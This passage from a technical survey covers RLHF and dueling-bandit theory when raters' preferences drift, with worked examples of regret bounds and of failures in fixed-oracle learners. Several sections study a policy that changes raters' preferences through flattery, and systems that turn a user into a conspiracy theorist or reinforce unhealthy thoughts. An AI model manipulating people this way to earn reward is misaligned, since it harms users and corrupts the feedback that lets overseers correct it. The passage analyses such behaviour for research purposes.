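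They also show how to measure such drift. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly trend from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this trend from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An RLHF developer could measure drift in a similar way by including a fixed set of response pairs in every weekly batch. With 2,500 verdicts a week on this set, about 2.5% of Meta's average volume, the weekly average would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

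### Influence by the model's own outputs

Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher votes to people judging a response against what they have come to expect from chatbots in general. As the models improve, a model that stays the same looks worse. The data fit this explanation but cannot prove it, because the average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a single strong model.

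Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between models than in an earlier experiment. They suggest that their raters may have become used to better models since then, but they considered a change in how the models generated text the more likely cause.

A model could also change which of two responses people prefer. RLHF might reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information if these win raters over. But a rater who has always liked flattery has a fixed preference, even if it is a weakness. Flattery causes drift only if reading it changes how the rater later judges the same pair of responses, and nobody appears to have measured that in an RLHF project.

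### The case for a fixed oracle

For a short run with clear guidelines, a fixed oracle may be a good approximation. If paid raters' choices were as stable as those of Arena voters in 2024, the average win probability would change by less than about 0.8 percentage points over a 14-week run. A learner would need nearly 4,000 judgments of a single pair to reduce random error to that level. Written guidelines, such as Meta's separate ones for helpfulness and safety, should also help keep choices stable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it.

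Developers can also keep the oracle fixed by using an AI model as the rater. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model's judgments for harmlessness. A model with frozen weights is very consistent. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled the same 1,000 texts twice, and the agreement between the two rounds was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agreement between two different models was 0.80, so replacing the rater would change the oracle.

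A developer who uses another company's hosted model may not control when the model changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' scores for about a month. After 25 days, Gemini and the Claude models were still closer to their own earlier scores than to most other models' scores from the same day. The average gap between Mistral's own scores rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of one mid-month change to its system. That change counts as a single switch (S = 1) in the theory.

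If the rater is a frozen AI model, the theorems' fixed-preference assumption holds exactly, but the theorems then guarantee performance only by that model's standards, which can become outdated. Experiments with such raters, or with simulated drift like those of Son and colleagues, cannot measure how much human preferences move.

### Which preferences should count?

Suppose preferences do change during a run. Someone then has to decide which ones the final policy should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. This state can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect it. They compare eight possible objectives, including these three:

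| Preferences that count | Objective |
|---|---|
| Initial | Sum of rewards by the preferences held at the start, θ₀ |
| Current | Sum of rewards, each by the preferences held at that moment, θₜ |
| Privileged | Sum of rewards by one set of preferences chosen as the right one, θ* |

Training on a reward model that is never updated resembles the first objective. It can lock people into views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thoughts because it was trained on the preferences the user had while endorsing them. Retraining the reward model may not help, because a person kept in that state may express the same preferences again.

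Dynamic regret corresponds to the second objective. In another example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates the first step of this influence at −100, but the changed Bob rates each later step at +100. The total is positive from the third step on, so the system does best by changing him.

The third objective avoids both problems if someone can identify the right preferences, which is a moral judgment that no dataset can settle. Shi and colleagues make such a choice when they measure every source of feedback against one ideal oracle and treat departures from it as errors. They list drift in raters' calibration as one cause of these departures.

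Which verdicts should count depends on why preferences moved. After a deliberate change in guidelines, the new verdicts should count. If the raters were tired, the earlier ones are probably better. If a rater has learned to spot factual errors, there is good reason to prefer their later verdicts. If only the pool has changed, neither the first raters nor the last have special authority, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the pool was meant to represent. A verdict label alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

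Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no AI at all. Among these, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

### Drift caused by the policy

If a learner's own earlier responses produced the preferences that now judge it, low dynamic regret may mean very little.

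Suppose raters at first prefer a careful answer to a flattering one with probability 0.8. Each flattering answer they read lowers this probability slightly, until it reaches 0.2 after 1,000 rounds and stays there. Careful answers don't change it. As before, the loss in a round is the chance that the better answer beats the learner's, minus 1/2.

A learner that always flatters loses 0.3 in the first round. The loss shrinks to zero by round 500, when raters are indifferent, and after that they prefer flattery. Total dynamic regret is about 75, however long the run. A learner that always gives careful answers has zero regret. Over a million rounds, both learners have average regret close to zero, although only the flattering one has changed its raters' preferences. It would have lost 0.3 in every round, or 300,000 in total, if regret were measured by the raters' initial preferences.

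Dynamic regret even penalises the flattering learner for switching to careful answers. If it switches after round 1,000, it loses 0.3 in each later round because its raters now want flattery. The amount of drift, V, also depends on the learner. It is 0.6 if the learner flatters and zero if it is careful, so V no longer measures how changeable the raters are.

The learners in online RLHF theory don't plan ahead, so they have no incentive to change raters for the sake of a later reward. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because short-sighted choices can also change people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but erodes people's trust.

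To identify influence, they compare how a person's preferences develop with the AI and without it. An RLHF developer could approximate this with a control group of raters who judge a fixed set of pairs every week without seeing the new model's responses. Other raters would judge the same pairs alongside their usual work. A growing difference between the groups would suggest that the model is influencing raters. Drift common to both groups would have another cause, possibly other chatbots that raters use outside work.

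## How do dueling-bandit algorithms follow changing preferences?

Some dueling-bandit algorithms have guarantees for changing preferences, but they choose from a short list of K options, which is a simpler problem than training a language model. Saha and Gupta gave the first efficient algorithm with optimal dynamic regret for dueling bandits with changing preferences. With ten options and ten changes in a million rounds, their bound is about three times as large as the bound for fixed preferences. Later algorithms don't need to know in advance how much preferences will change, but the strongest such guarantee is impossible for some preferences.

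An option's loss is still the chance that the benchmark beats it, minus 1/2. Regret here averages the losses of both options in each pair, so exploration always counts toward regret.

### Two players with opposite rewards

Saha and Gupta's basic algorithm, DEX3.P, splits the learner into two players, each with its own weight for every option. All weights start at 1. In each round:

1. Each player turns its weights into probabilities. A share 1 − γ of the probability follows the weights, and the remaining γ goes equally to all K options.
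2. Each player draws one option, and a rater compares the two.
3. The first player gets a reward of 1 if its option won and 0 if it lost. The second player gets the opposite.
4. Each player estimates the reward of every option. For the option it drew, the estimate is the reward plus a small bonus β, divided by the probability of drawing that option. For the others it is β divided by their probability.
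5. Each player multiplies every option's weight by exp(η × estimate), where η is the learning rate.

Dividing by the probability makes up for missing feedback. A player that draws an option 1% of the time gets feedback on it in one round out of a hundred, so each win counts a hundred times. The bonus lets Saha and Gupta prove that their bound holds with high probability instead of only on average.

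For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, their settings are η ≈ 0.00024 and γ ≈ 0.0048. Each player draws every option at least 480 times on average, however badly the option has done. A win multiplies the weight of an option drawn at this minimum rate by about 1.65, but the weight of an option drawn half the time by only 1.0005.

Each player faces an opponent that keeps changing, so its rewards can be treated as adversarial. Exponential weights were designed for adversarial rewards and have regret of about √(KT) against any single option, whatever the rewards. The two players' chances of winning a duel add up to 1, so the regret of the pair is half the sum of their individual regrets. This gives the static bound of order √(KT) for any sequence of preference tables. The algorithm stores 2K weights and never estimates the K² entries of a table.

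### The winner of the averaged table

The static bound also holds against any fixed mixture of options. Saha and Gupta point out that DEX3.P therefore competes with the von Neumann winner of the average of all T preference tables.

That winner may suit no rater at any point in the run. Suppose all raters rank three responses a, b, c in the first third of the run, b, c, a in the second third and c, a, b in the last. Each period has an obvious best response, but in the averaged table a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, so the von Neumann winner chooses each response a third of the time. In the last period, c would beat that policy 83% of the time.

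### Returning weight to discarded options

DEX3.S, the version for dynamic regret, changes only the last step. After each update, it adds a small fraction (e/T, where e ≈ 2.718) of the total weight to every option's weight.

The effect is easiest to see with two options, one reversal halfway through a million rounds, and η = 0.001, the value Saha and Gupta's formula gives for this case. For simplicity, this calculation omits the bonus β. While option 1 always wins, the weight of option 2 relative to option 1 falls by about 0.05% per round. With exponential weights alone, this ratio falls to e^(−250) by the halfway point. After the reversal it rises at the same rate, so the two weights become equal again only at the end of the run.

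With the returned weight, option 2 gains 0.00027% of the total each round. Its share stops falling at about 0.5%, where this gain balances the loss. After the reversal, option 2 catches up in only about 10,000 rounds.

In simulations with K = S = 10, DEX3.S did only slightly better than DEX3.P and an older algorithm, REX3, neither of which has a guarantee for dynamic regret. This is perhaps partly because the simulated changes were small. At each change point, every win probability moved by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the best option may often have stayed the same. The bonus β also helps a discarded option recover, because it is largest for options with a low probability of being chosen.

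### The dynamic rates

The table shows Saha and Gupta's rates without constants and logarithmic factors, for T = 1,000,000 and K = S = V = 10.

| What the learner knows | Regret | Total | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences never change | √(KT) | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| The number of switches S | √(SKT) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Neither S nor V | S√(KT) | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| The total variation V | (VK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 46,000 | 0.046 |

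The second rate is what a learner would achieve if it were given the times of the changes and restarted after each one. Each of ten stretches of 100,000 rounds would add √(10 × 100,000) = 1,000 to the regret, for a total of 10,000. DEX3.S matches this rate without being given those times, but it needs S to set its learning rate. If S is unknown, Saha and Gupta use a learning rate √S times smaller, which makes the learner react more slowly to every change.

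For gradual drift, the proof divides the run into blocks and compares the learner with the best fixed option in each. Shorter blocks require more frequent relearning, but in longer blocks the best option at the start may no longer be the best by the end. These two sources of regret balance at a block length of K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), which is about 4,600 rounds here.

No algorithm can improve on the rates for known S or known V by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof divides the run into stretches, each with a winner, unknown to the learner, that beats every other option with probability 1/2 + ε. Option 1 beats everything except the winner with the same probability, and all remaining pairs are evenly matched. Finding the winner takes about K/ε² comparisons. With ten options and stretches of 100,000 rounds, setting ε = 0.01 makes the search last as long as the stretch. The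 learner then loses about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. For the bound in terms of V, the worst case has about 215 stretches with ε ≈ 0.046. The preference changes then add up to about 10, and the learner loses about 46,000.

These totals are useful for comparing situations but not for predicting actual losses. The theorems also contain a factor ln(KT/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. At δ = 0.05 this factor is about 19, which raises the bound for known V to almost 900,000, although a learner that picks the worst option every time loses at most 500,000.

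### Detecting changes without knowing S

A developer collecting preferences can't know in advance how often they will change. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) presents an early algorithm, Beat the Winner Reset, that doesn't require the number of changes or the length of the run as input. However, its guarantee is for weak regret, which counts only the better option in each pair.

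Kleine Buening and Saha removed the need to know S for the usual regret. Their algorithm, ANACONDA, assumes that every round has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. It works as follows:

1. An episode starts with all K options in a set of good options, and with a random timetable of replays.
2. In each round the learner draws two options at random from those currently active and compares them.
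3. It removes an option from the good set if another option has clearly outperformed it over some stretch of the episode. For a stretch of n rounds, the total estimated lead must exceed about K√n, times a logarithmic factor.
4. During a replay, which lasts 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two rounds, all K options become active again. Options can also leave the good set because of what happens in a replay.
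5. When the good set is empty, the learner starts a new episode.

Without replays, an option the learner had removed could become the best undetected. Short replays detect large changes quickly, but small changes take longer replays to detect. A replay of length m starts s rounds into the episode with probability 1/√(ms). At 10,000 rounds into the episode, a 16-round replay starts about once every 400 rounds and a 1,024-round replay about once every 3,200.

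This timetable keeps the regret from checking low. While preferences are steady, a replay of length m adds about √m regret. Multiplying that by the replay's probability gives an expected regret of 1/√s per round, which adds up to about 2√T over the run for each of the roughly 20 replay lengths. Kleine Buening and Saha also show that, with high probability, the learner starts a new episode only if the winner has changed.

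ANACONDA's regret is about K√(S′T), where S′ is the number of times the Condorcet winner changes, so changes among the other options no longer count. In the earlier example where options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other, S is T − 1 but S′ is zero. When every switch changes the winner, ANACONDA has a better rate than DEX3.S without knowledge of S only if there are more switches than options. With K = 10 and 100 switches, the rate is 100,000 for ANACONDA and 316,000 for DEX3.S.

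### Significant shifts

Even a change of winner may be harmless. If two almost equally good options keep alternating as the winner, a learner that stays with either loses very little. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies a measure of preference change that ignores such alternations. Kleine Buening and Saha had adapted the measure from work on ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward.

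An option has significant regret over a stretch of n rounds if its total loss to the winners of those rounds is at least √(Kn). A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some stretch since the previous shift. Until then, at least one option is safe, meaning a learner could have stayed with it without significant regret.

With ten options, an option that loses 0.1 per round reaches the threshold after 1,000 rounds, and an option that loses 0.01 per round reaches it after 100,000 rounds. A reversal that causes a loss of 0.1 per round but lasts only 500 rounds ends before reaching the threshold, so it isn't counted.

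Suk and Agarwal asked whether a learner can achieve regret of about √(KLT) without knowing L, the number of significant shifts. (With no shifts, the target is √(KT).) The answer depends on the structure of the preferences.

### Three options and a fair coin

The counterexample has three options and two preference tables that are mirror images of each other. Before each round, a fair coin flip determines which table applies.

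| Chance of winning | First table | Mirror image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 against option 2 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| Option 2 against option 3 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| Option 1 against option 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Option 1 is the winner in the first table, and option 3 is the winner in its mirror image. Option 2 loses only ε per round in either case. If ε is below 1/√T, its total loss is below √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds, so option 2 is safe throughout and there are no significant shifts. Options 1 and 3 each lose 1/2 in half of the rounds, or 1/4 per round on average.

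But the learner cannot discover that option 2 is the safe one. Whichever pair it compares, each option wins with probability 1/2, because the learner doesn't observe the coin toss. Past verdicts don't help, since the coin is tossed afresh each round.

Always playing option 2 would work here, but the learner could only choose it by luck. Suk and Agarwal consider a second world in which options 2 and 3 swap roles, so option 3 is safe. The verdicts are fair coin tosses there too, so on average the learner plays each option as often in one world as in the other. Options 2 and 3 together make up at most all of the learner's picks, so at least one of them makes up at most half. In the world where that option is safe, at least half of the picks lose 1/4 on average, so the regret is at least T/8.

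For a million rounds, T/8 is 125,000, while the target √(KT) is about 1,700. Since T/8 is the regret averaged over coin tosses, some sequence of tables causes at least that much regret.

The result doesn't contradict the earlier rates, because they depend on different counts of changes. In this example the table changes in about half of all rounds, the winner changes with it, and one entry jumps between 0 and 1. S, S′ and V are therefore all about T/2, so bounds such as √(SKT) exceed the largest possible regret and the example cannot violate them.

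Static regret doesn't help here because every entry in the averaged table is 1/2, so all policies tie. DEX3.P's static guarantee therefore holds even if the learner plays only risky options.

### Conditions that make significant shifts learnable

Suk and Agarwal prove that the target is achievable if preferences satisfy two conditions. Both require that the options can be ranked in each round, though the ranking may change between rounds. Suppose a ranks above b and b above c. The lead of one option over another is its chance of winning minus 1/2.

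- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** a's lead over c is at least as large as a's lead over b and b's lead over c.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** a's lead over c is at most the sum of those two leads.

If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 65% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least 65% of the time, and the stochastic triangle inequality limits that rate to 75%. The Bradley-Terry model gives 73.6%. Kleine Buening and Saha note that models of this kind always satisfy both conditions, even if the reward scores change over time.

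Together, the conditions let the learner measure other options against a safe one, because an option's loss to the winner is then at most its loss to the safe option plus twice the safe option's own loss to the winner. This bound fails in the counterexample, where option 3 loses to option 2 and option 2 loses to option 1 by only ε each, yet option 3 loses to option 1 every time. The counterexample violates the triangle inequality but not strong transitivity. Suk and Agarwal give a similar construction that violates only strong transitivity, so neither condition is enough alone.

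Online RLHF with a changing Bradley-Terry reward over a short list of options can meet the conditions for the strongest of these guarantees. Nash learning can't in general, because its general preference functions allow cycles, which rule out a ranking.

Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, uses episodes and random replays like ANACONDA, but it always compares the current candidate with a random active option. With ten active options, it compares the candidate with each of them about once every ten rounds, while ANACONDA compares a given pair about once every hundred. This improves the rate from K√(LT) to √(KLT), or from about 32,000 to 10,000 for K = L = 10 and a million rounds. If another option builds up a clear lead over the sequence of past candidates, it becomes the new candidate. METASWIFT doesn't rank the options, because harmless changes could keep reshuffling the ranking.

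In an experiment with ten options and 50,000 rounds, the researchers tested how much regret this adaptability adds. They shuffled the ranking at random at each change. The table gives average regret over 50 trials.

| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filtering, designed for fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
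| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

METASWIFT had over 20 times the regret of the fixed-preference algorithm when preferences never changed, but less than a quarter of its regret when they changed four times. A developer who is confident that preferences are stable would be accepting much higher regret to guard against changes they don't expect. However, the experiment fully reshuffled preferences, which is more drastic than any change the evidence on raters suggests.

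### Weaker conditions and Borda scores

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) includes a regret bound that doesn't require a full ranking of the options. It requires only that, in each round, some option does at least as well as every other option against each possible opponent, so the remaining options can form cycles. With K options and T rounds, the regret is about A^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · T^(2/3), where A is the number of periods during which one option stays approximately as good as the changing winner.

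The three-option example satisfies this condition, but no option stays approximately as good as the winner for much longer than 72 rounds. A is then about T/72, and the bound comes to T/2, the largest possible regret, so this result doesn't avoid the impossibility either.

Another approach is to define the best option as the one with the highest Borda score, which is an option's average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Some option always has the highest score, even if preferences are circular. But that option can lose to another option more often than it wins. For example, if a beats b 51% of the time and c 60% of the time, while b always beats c, then b has the highest Borda score.

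Borda regret also grows faster. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) showed that the best possible static rate is K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and left dynamic regret as an open question. Saha and Gupta gave a first dynamic bound, which is about 136,000 for K = S = 10 and a million rounds. Suk and Agarwal's bound for the same case is about 46,000. It requires no assumptions about preferences and no knowledge of the number of changes, and its rate is optimal up to logarithms.

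This is consistent with the impossibility result because option 2 in the three-option example is not safe when judged by Borda score. Its score is always 1/2, about 1/6 below the best score in each round. Significant Borda shifts, which have a threshold of K^(1/3) · n^(2/3), therefore occur about every 650 rounds.

### Prompts, features and continuous choices

Saha and Gupta wrote that extending their results to "contextual scenarios", where the best option can depend on something like a prompt, would be practically important. Several extensions bring dueling bandits closer to language models, but each lacks something online RLHF would need. The rates below omit constants and logarithms in T.

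| Work | What it adds | Regret | Benchmark | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contextual Dueling Bandits* | Prompts and N candidate policies | √(KT · log N) | Fixed | Comparisons |
| *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* | d features | (d · log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Fixed | Comparisons |
| *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* | Choices that affect the next prompt | (H³MK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Fixed | Comparisons |
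| *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* | A continuous range of options | T^(3/4) · √(1 + path/diameter) | Changing | Comparisons |
| *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* | d features and option sets that vary by round | d^(3/4) · path^(1/4) · T^(3/4) / √κ | Changing | Numerical rewards |

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, handle prompts by letting two players choose among policies, which map prompts to options. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses both the prompts and the preferences. The regret bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, but the algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number itself. With 100 prompts and ten responses to each, there are 10^100 possible policies. The regret bound for a million rounds would be only about 48,000, but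 no computer could store a weight for each policy.

Features can reduce the dependence on K. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) includes an exponential-weights algorithm for linear preferences that an adversary controls. With ten features, a million options and a million rounds, its regret rate gives about 52,000, compared with a million for K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Regret here is measured against a single option for the whole run, so low regret doesn't show that the learner follows changes.

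In a conversation, a response can affect what the user writes next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, model this with sessions of H steps and a finite set of user states, where the pair of responses shown influences the next state. Preferences may change arbitrarily between sessions, but they don't react to the learner, because an adversary fixes them all before the first session. They prove that the pair's influence on the next state raises the best achievable regret by a factor of H^(1/3), about 2.2 for ten steps.

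Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, prove dynamic regret bounds for options that vary continuously, such as the weights for mixing several reward models. In each round, the learner tries two settings, one a small distance from its current setting in a random direction and the other the same distance in the opposite direction, and a rater compares the results. The learner then adjusts its setting as if the slope pointed in the direction of the winner. A single comparison gives a very poor estimate of the slope, but the errors largely cancel over many rounds.

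The path in their rate is the total distance the benchmark moves, and the learner doesn't need to know it. If the benchmark moves nine times the diameter of the range over a million rounds, the rate gives 100,000. The rate requires each round's loss to be a convex function of the settings. The length of the slope estimate is also proportional to d/h, where d is the number of settings, so the method suits a handful of settings better than the billions of weights in a language model.

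*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) comes closest to the linear reward models in RLHF theory. Its reward parameter θ can move, the options can differ in every round, and old observations gradually lose influence. It covers the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model as one case. However, its learner picks one option and sees a reward for it, whereas a dueling learner picks two and sees only the winner. For d = 10, κ = 0.197 and ten abrupt changes in a million rounds, the paper's rate for abrupt changes gives a regret of about 172,000. The rate in the table is close to useless for a parameter that moves a total distance of 10 gradually, since it gives about 710,000.

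*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers both fixed and adversarial preferences when the learner can show more than two options at once, even if the number shown varies from round to round.

No published algorithm appears to combine prompts, pairwise verdicts and a dynamic regret guarantee with a KL penalty.

### What separates these results from language models

**These algorithms choose among few options.** If regret grows as √(SKT), where S is the number of switches, K the number of options and T the number of comparisons, the average loss stays below 0.1 only when T exceeds 100 × S × K. With ten switches, that means 10,000 comparisons for ten options and a billion for a million possible responses. A language model can write far more than a million different responses.

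**These algorithms don't account for prompts.** A developer could treat every prompt as a separate bandit, but the learner then couldn't use what it learned from one prompt on another. With 1,000 prompts, this would multiply the regret bound by √1,000, from 10,000 to about 316,000 in the earlier example. Tiapkin and colleagues write the language-model problem as a dueling bandit with prompts, but they assume a fixed preference function.

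**There is no KL penalty.** DEX3.P and DEX3.S explore by sometimes drawing uniformly from all options. For a language model, a text drawn this way would almost certainly be gibberish, and a policy that wrote such texts would be very far from π₀. Sampling from π₀ would be a more sensible way to explore, but these theorems don't cover it. Under a fixed oracle, the penalty allows regret that grows like log T, but the theorems don't show whether it has a similar advantage when preferences change.

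**The learner updates after every comparison.** RLHF developers have typically updated their models about once a week. At 26,000 comparisons a week, the best block length in the example with V = 10 is little more than a day, so weekly updates would be too slow to follow such drift at the theorem's rate. Saha and Gupta list delayed feedback as an open problem.

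## What happens when a learner built for a fixed oracle meets changing preferences?

When preferences change, the learner's estimate can keep reflecting the old preferences for a long time because the old comparisons outnumber the new ones. The learner may also have stopped collecting the comparisons that would reveal the change. A problem with one prompt and two responses shows both effects. Raters prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7 for the first 10,000 comparisons, and with probability 0.3 after that.

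### Old verdicts outvote new ones

Suppose that raters compare A with B in every round and that the main policy always writes the response with the higher estimated chance of winning. After n comparisons under the new preferences, the pooled estimate of A's chance is about

(7,000 + 0.3n) / (10,000 + n).

A's estimated win rate stays above one half until n reaches 10,000. Until then the policy outputs A, which B now beats 70% of the time, so it loses 0.2 per round and about 2,000 in total. The delay is as long as the stable period before the change. If the old preferences had lasted for 100,000 comparisons, the learner would need another 100,000 to switch to B and would lose about 20,000.

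An estimate based on only the last 500 comparisons reverses about 250 comparisons after the preferences change, adding about 50 to the regret. Noise in the verdicts usually shifts the reversal by no more than 50 comparisons in either direction.

The pooled estimate also looks far more certain than it should, because its usual 95% confidence interval, shown in the table, allows only for random noise.

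| Comparisons since the change | Pooled estimate | 95% interval | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.691 to 0.709 | 0.3 |
| 2,500 | 0.620 | 0.611 to 0.629 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.493 to 0.507 | 0.3 |
| 90,000 | 0.340 | 0.337 to 0.343 | 0.3 |

The interval excludes the new probability from the moment of the change, and it takes about 20 million comparisons, or more than 14 years at 26,000 a week, to include it. The interval eventually does so because the estimate's error shrinks like 1/N as the total number of comparisons N grows, while the interval's width shrinks only like 1/√N. The proofs for online RLHF and iterative DPO require their confidence sets to contain the truth in every round.

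Optimism hardly helps. An optimistic learner judges B by the upper end of its confidence interval, which is 0.309 when preferences change. That upper end passes one half after about 9,300 new comparisons, instead of the 10,000 needed without optimism.

### Comparisons that reveal nothing

So far raters have compared A with B in every round, but in online RLHF the learner's policies determine which responses raters see. Both responses come from the current policy in the loop in Chen and colleagues' monograph, and in online DPO as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. If the policy writes A twice, each copy is equally likely to be chosen, so the comparison gives the learner no information about what raters prefer.

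With a weak KL penalty (a small β), a policy tuned to the old preferences almost always writes A for both responses in a comparison. A's 70% win rate over B corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the best policy for those preferences writes A (7/3)^(1/β) times as often as B.

| β | How often the policy writes B | A–B comparisons in 10,000 sampled pairs |
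|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2,600 |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 280 |
| 0.1 | 0.02%, or once in 4,800 draws | 4 |

Suppose the learner enters the new period with 10,000 A–B comparisons and refits after each new one. At β = 1, where 42% of sampled pairs initially compare A with B, the pooled estimate reverses after about 21,000 pairs. At β = 0.1, it reverses after about 1.5 million pairs, and the policy's cumulative loss is about 300,000. Collecting the first 1,000 new A–B comparisons takes 1.1 million of those pairs. Using only recent data doesn't solve this, because at β = 0.1 a window of 500 sampled pairs has less than a one-in-five chance of containing an A–B comparison.

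Online DPO can fail in a similar way even if preferences never change. Xie and colleagues prove this using an example with two responses and a reference model that rarely generates the better one. At β = 0.01, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first 134,000 rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. Their method, XPO, draws the second response in each pair from the reference model. In the A–B example, that makes half of all pairs informative at any β, and the pooled estimate reverses after about 20,000 pairs. But these figures depend on the reference model generating B often. If it generated B once in a thousand draws, 10,000 pairs would include only about ten useful comparisons.

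Xiong and colleagues' exploring policy helps only a little because of its KL limit. After 10,000 comparisons of A with B, with β = 0.1 and the limit's constant w set to 10, it can produce B at most about once in 1,000 draws.

In ordinary bandits without a KL penalty, very low regret requires this kind of neglect. A learner with logarithmic regret can try the worse of two options only about log T/Δ² times in T rounds, where Δ is the gap between the options. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, that is about 350 tries. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) uses this limit in a lower bound. An adversary who falsifies the early feedback can make the better option look worse, and the learner then avoids it for a long time.

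Assistants that remember a user's preferences have a related problem. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that remembers a preference for Coke becomes "confidently wrong" when the user switches to Sprite. It doesn't ask, because its memory already contains an answer. The paper proves that a learner without feedback on its actions can make a number of errors proportional to T after a single switch. A learner that updates at the first correction makes at most one error per switch. The rater can't make such a correction when shown two copies of A.

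The remedy is to keep testing rejected options, which DEX3.S does by returning weight to them. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg, 2026) schedules random checks for bandits with numerical rewards. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many trials, so the algorithm starts checks for the smaller gap half as often.

An RLHF developer could reserve some comparisons for the same purpose. If 5% of comparisons always compare A with B, an estimate from the last 500 of these would reverse after about 5,000 rounds, with a regret of about 1,000. This is easy with two known responses, but with a language model, raters may have come to prefer a response that nobody has thought to test.

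### A budget for departures from an ideal oracle

Shi and colleagues analyse online RLHF with raters whose verdicts are not always reliable. In each of T episodes, the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy each produce a response, and M label sources judge the pair. The sources can be people, AI models or automatic checks. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's response with probability pₜ*, while source m prefers it with probability pₜᵐ. The deviation budget ω limits the total difference for every source:

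Σₜ |pₜᵐ − pₜ*| ≤ ω.

The differences can vary between sources and depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy's quality is the chance that its response beats the reference policy's response under the ideal oracle, without a KL penalty. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy by this measure.

No learner can guarantee regret below the order of max(√(T/M), ω), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses two cases:

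- **Random noise.** All the sources are ideal, but one option is better than the others by only about 1/√(MT). The learner needs most of the run to find it.
- **Hidden preferences.** One of two options beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T and the other with probability 1/2, but every source tosses a fair coin. The verdicts don't show which option is better, so on average the learner picks the wrong one half the time and loses ω/2.

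In the second case, with a million episodes and ω = 10,000, the better option's true lead is one percentage point and the unavoidable loss is 5,000. Hiring more raters does not reduce this loss if none of their feedback shows the lead.

Collecting more labels per pair reduces only the noise term, and under a fixed labelling budget it doesn't reduce even that. With M labels for each of T pairs, noise adds an average error of about 1/√(MT), which depends only on the total number of labels. A million labels give an average error from noise of about 0.001, whether developers buy one label for each of a million pairs or four for each of 250,000.

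### How a few bad labels can mislead a learner

An optimistic learner that treats all labels as unbiased can do much worse than the lower bound. Shi and colleagues state that, in some problems, its regret is of order min(ω√T, T). To prove this, they convert the RLHF problem into a corrupted linear bandit, in which an adversary alters some of the rewards the learner sees. They rely on earlier papers about such bandits for the last step.

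A few faulty labels can make a learner abandon the better response for good. Suppose raters compare each response with a fixed baseline, which A beats half the time and B beats 70% of the time. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses the response with the higher upper limit, which is its average so far plus √(ln T / n) after n verdicts. If a faulty form records B's first 56 verdicts as losses in a run of a million rounds, B's upper limit falls to 0.497, while A's almost certainly stays above 0.5. The learner then never tries B again, and its regret is about 200,000, although the faulty labels use up a budget of only 56 × 0.7, or about 39.

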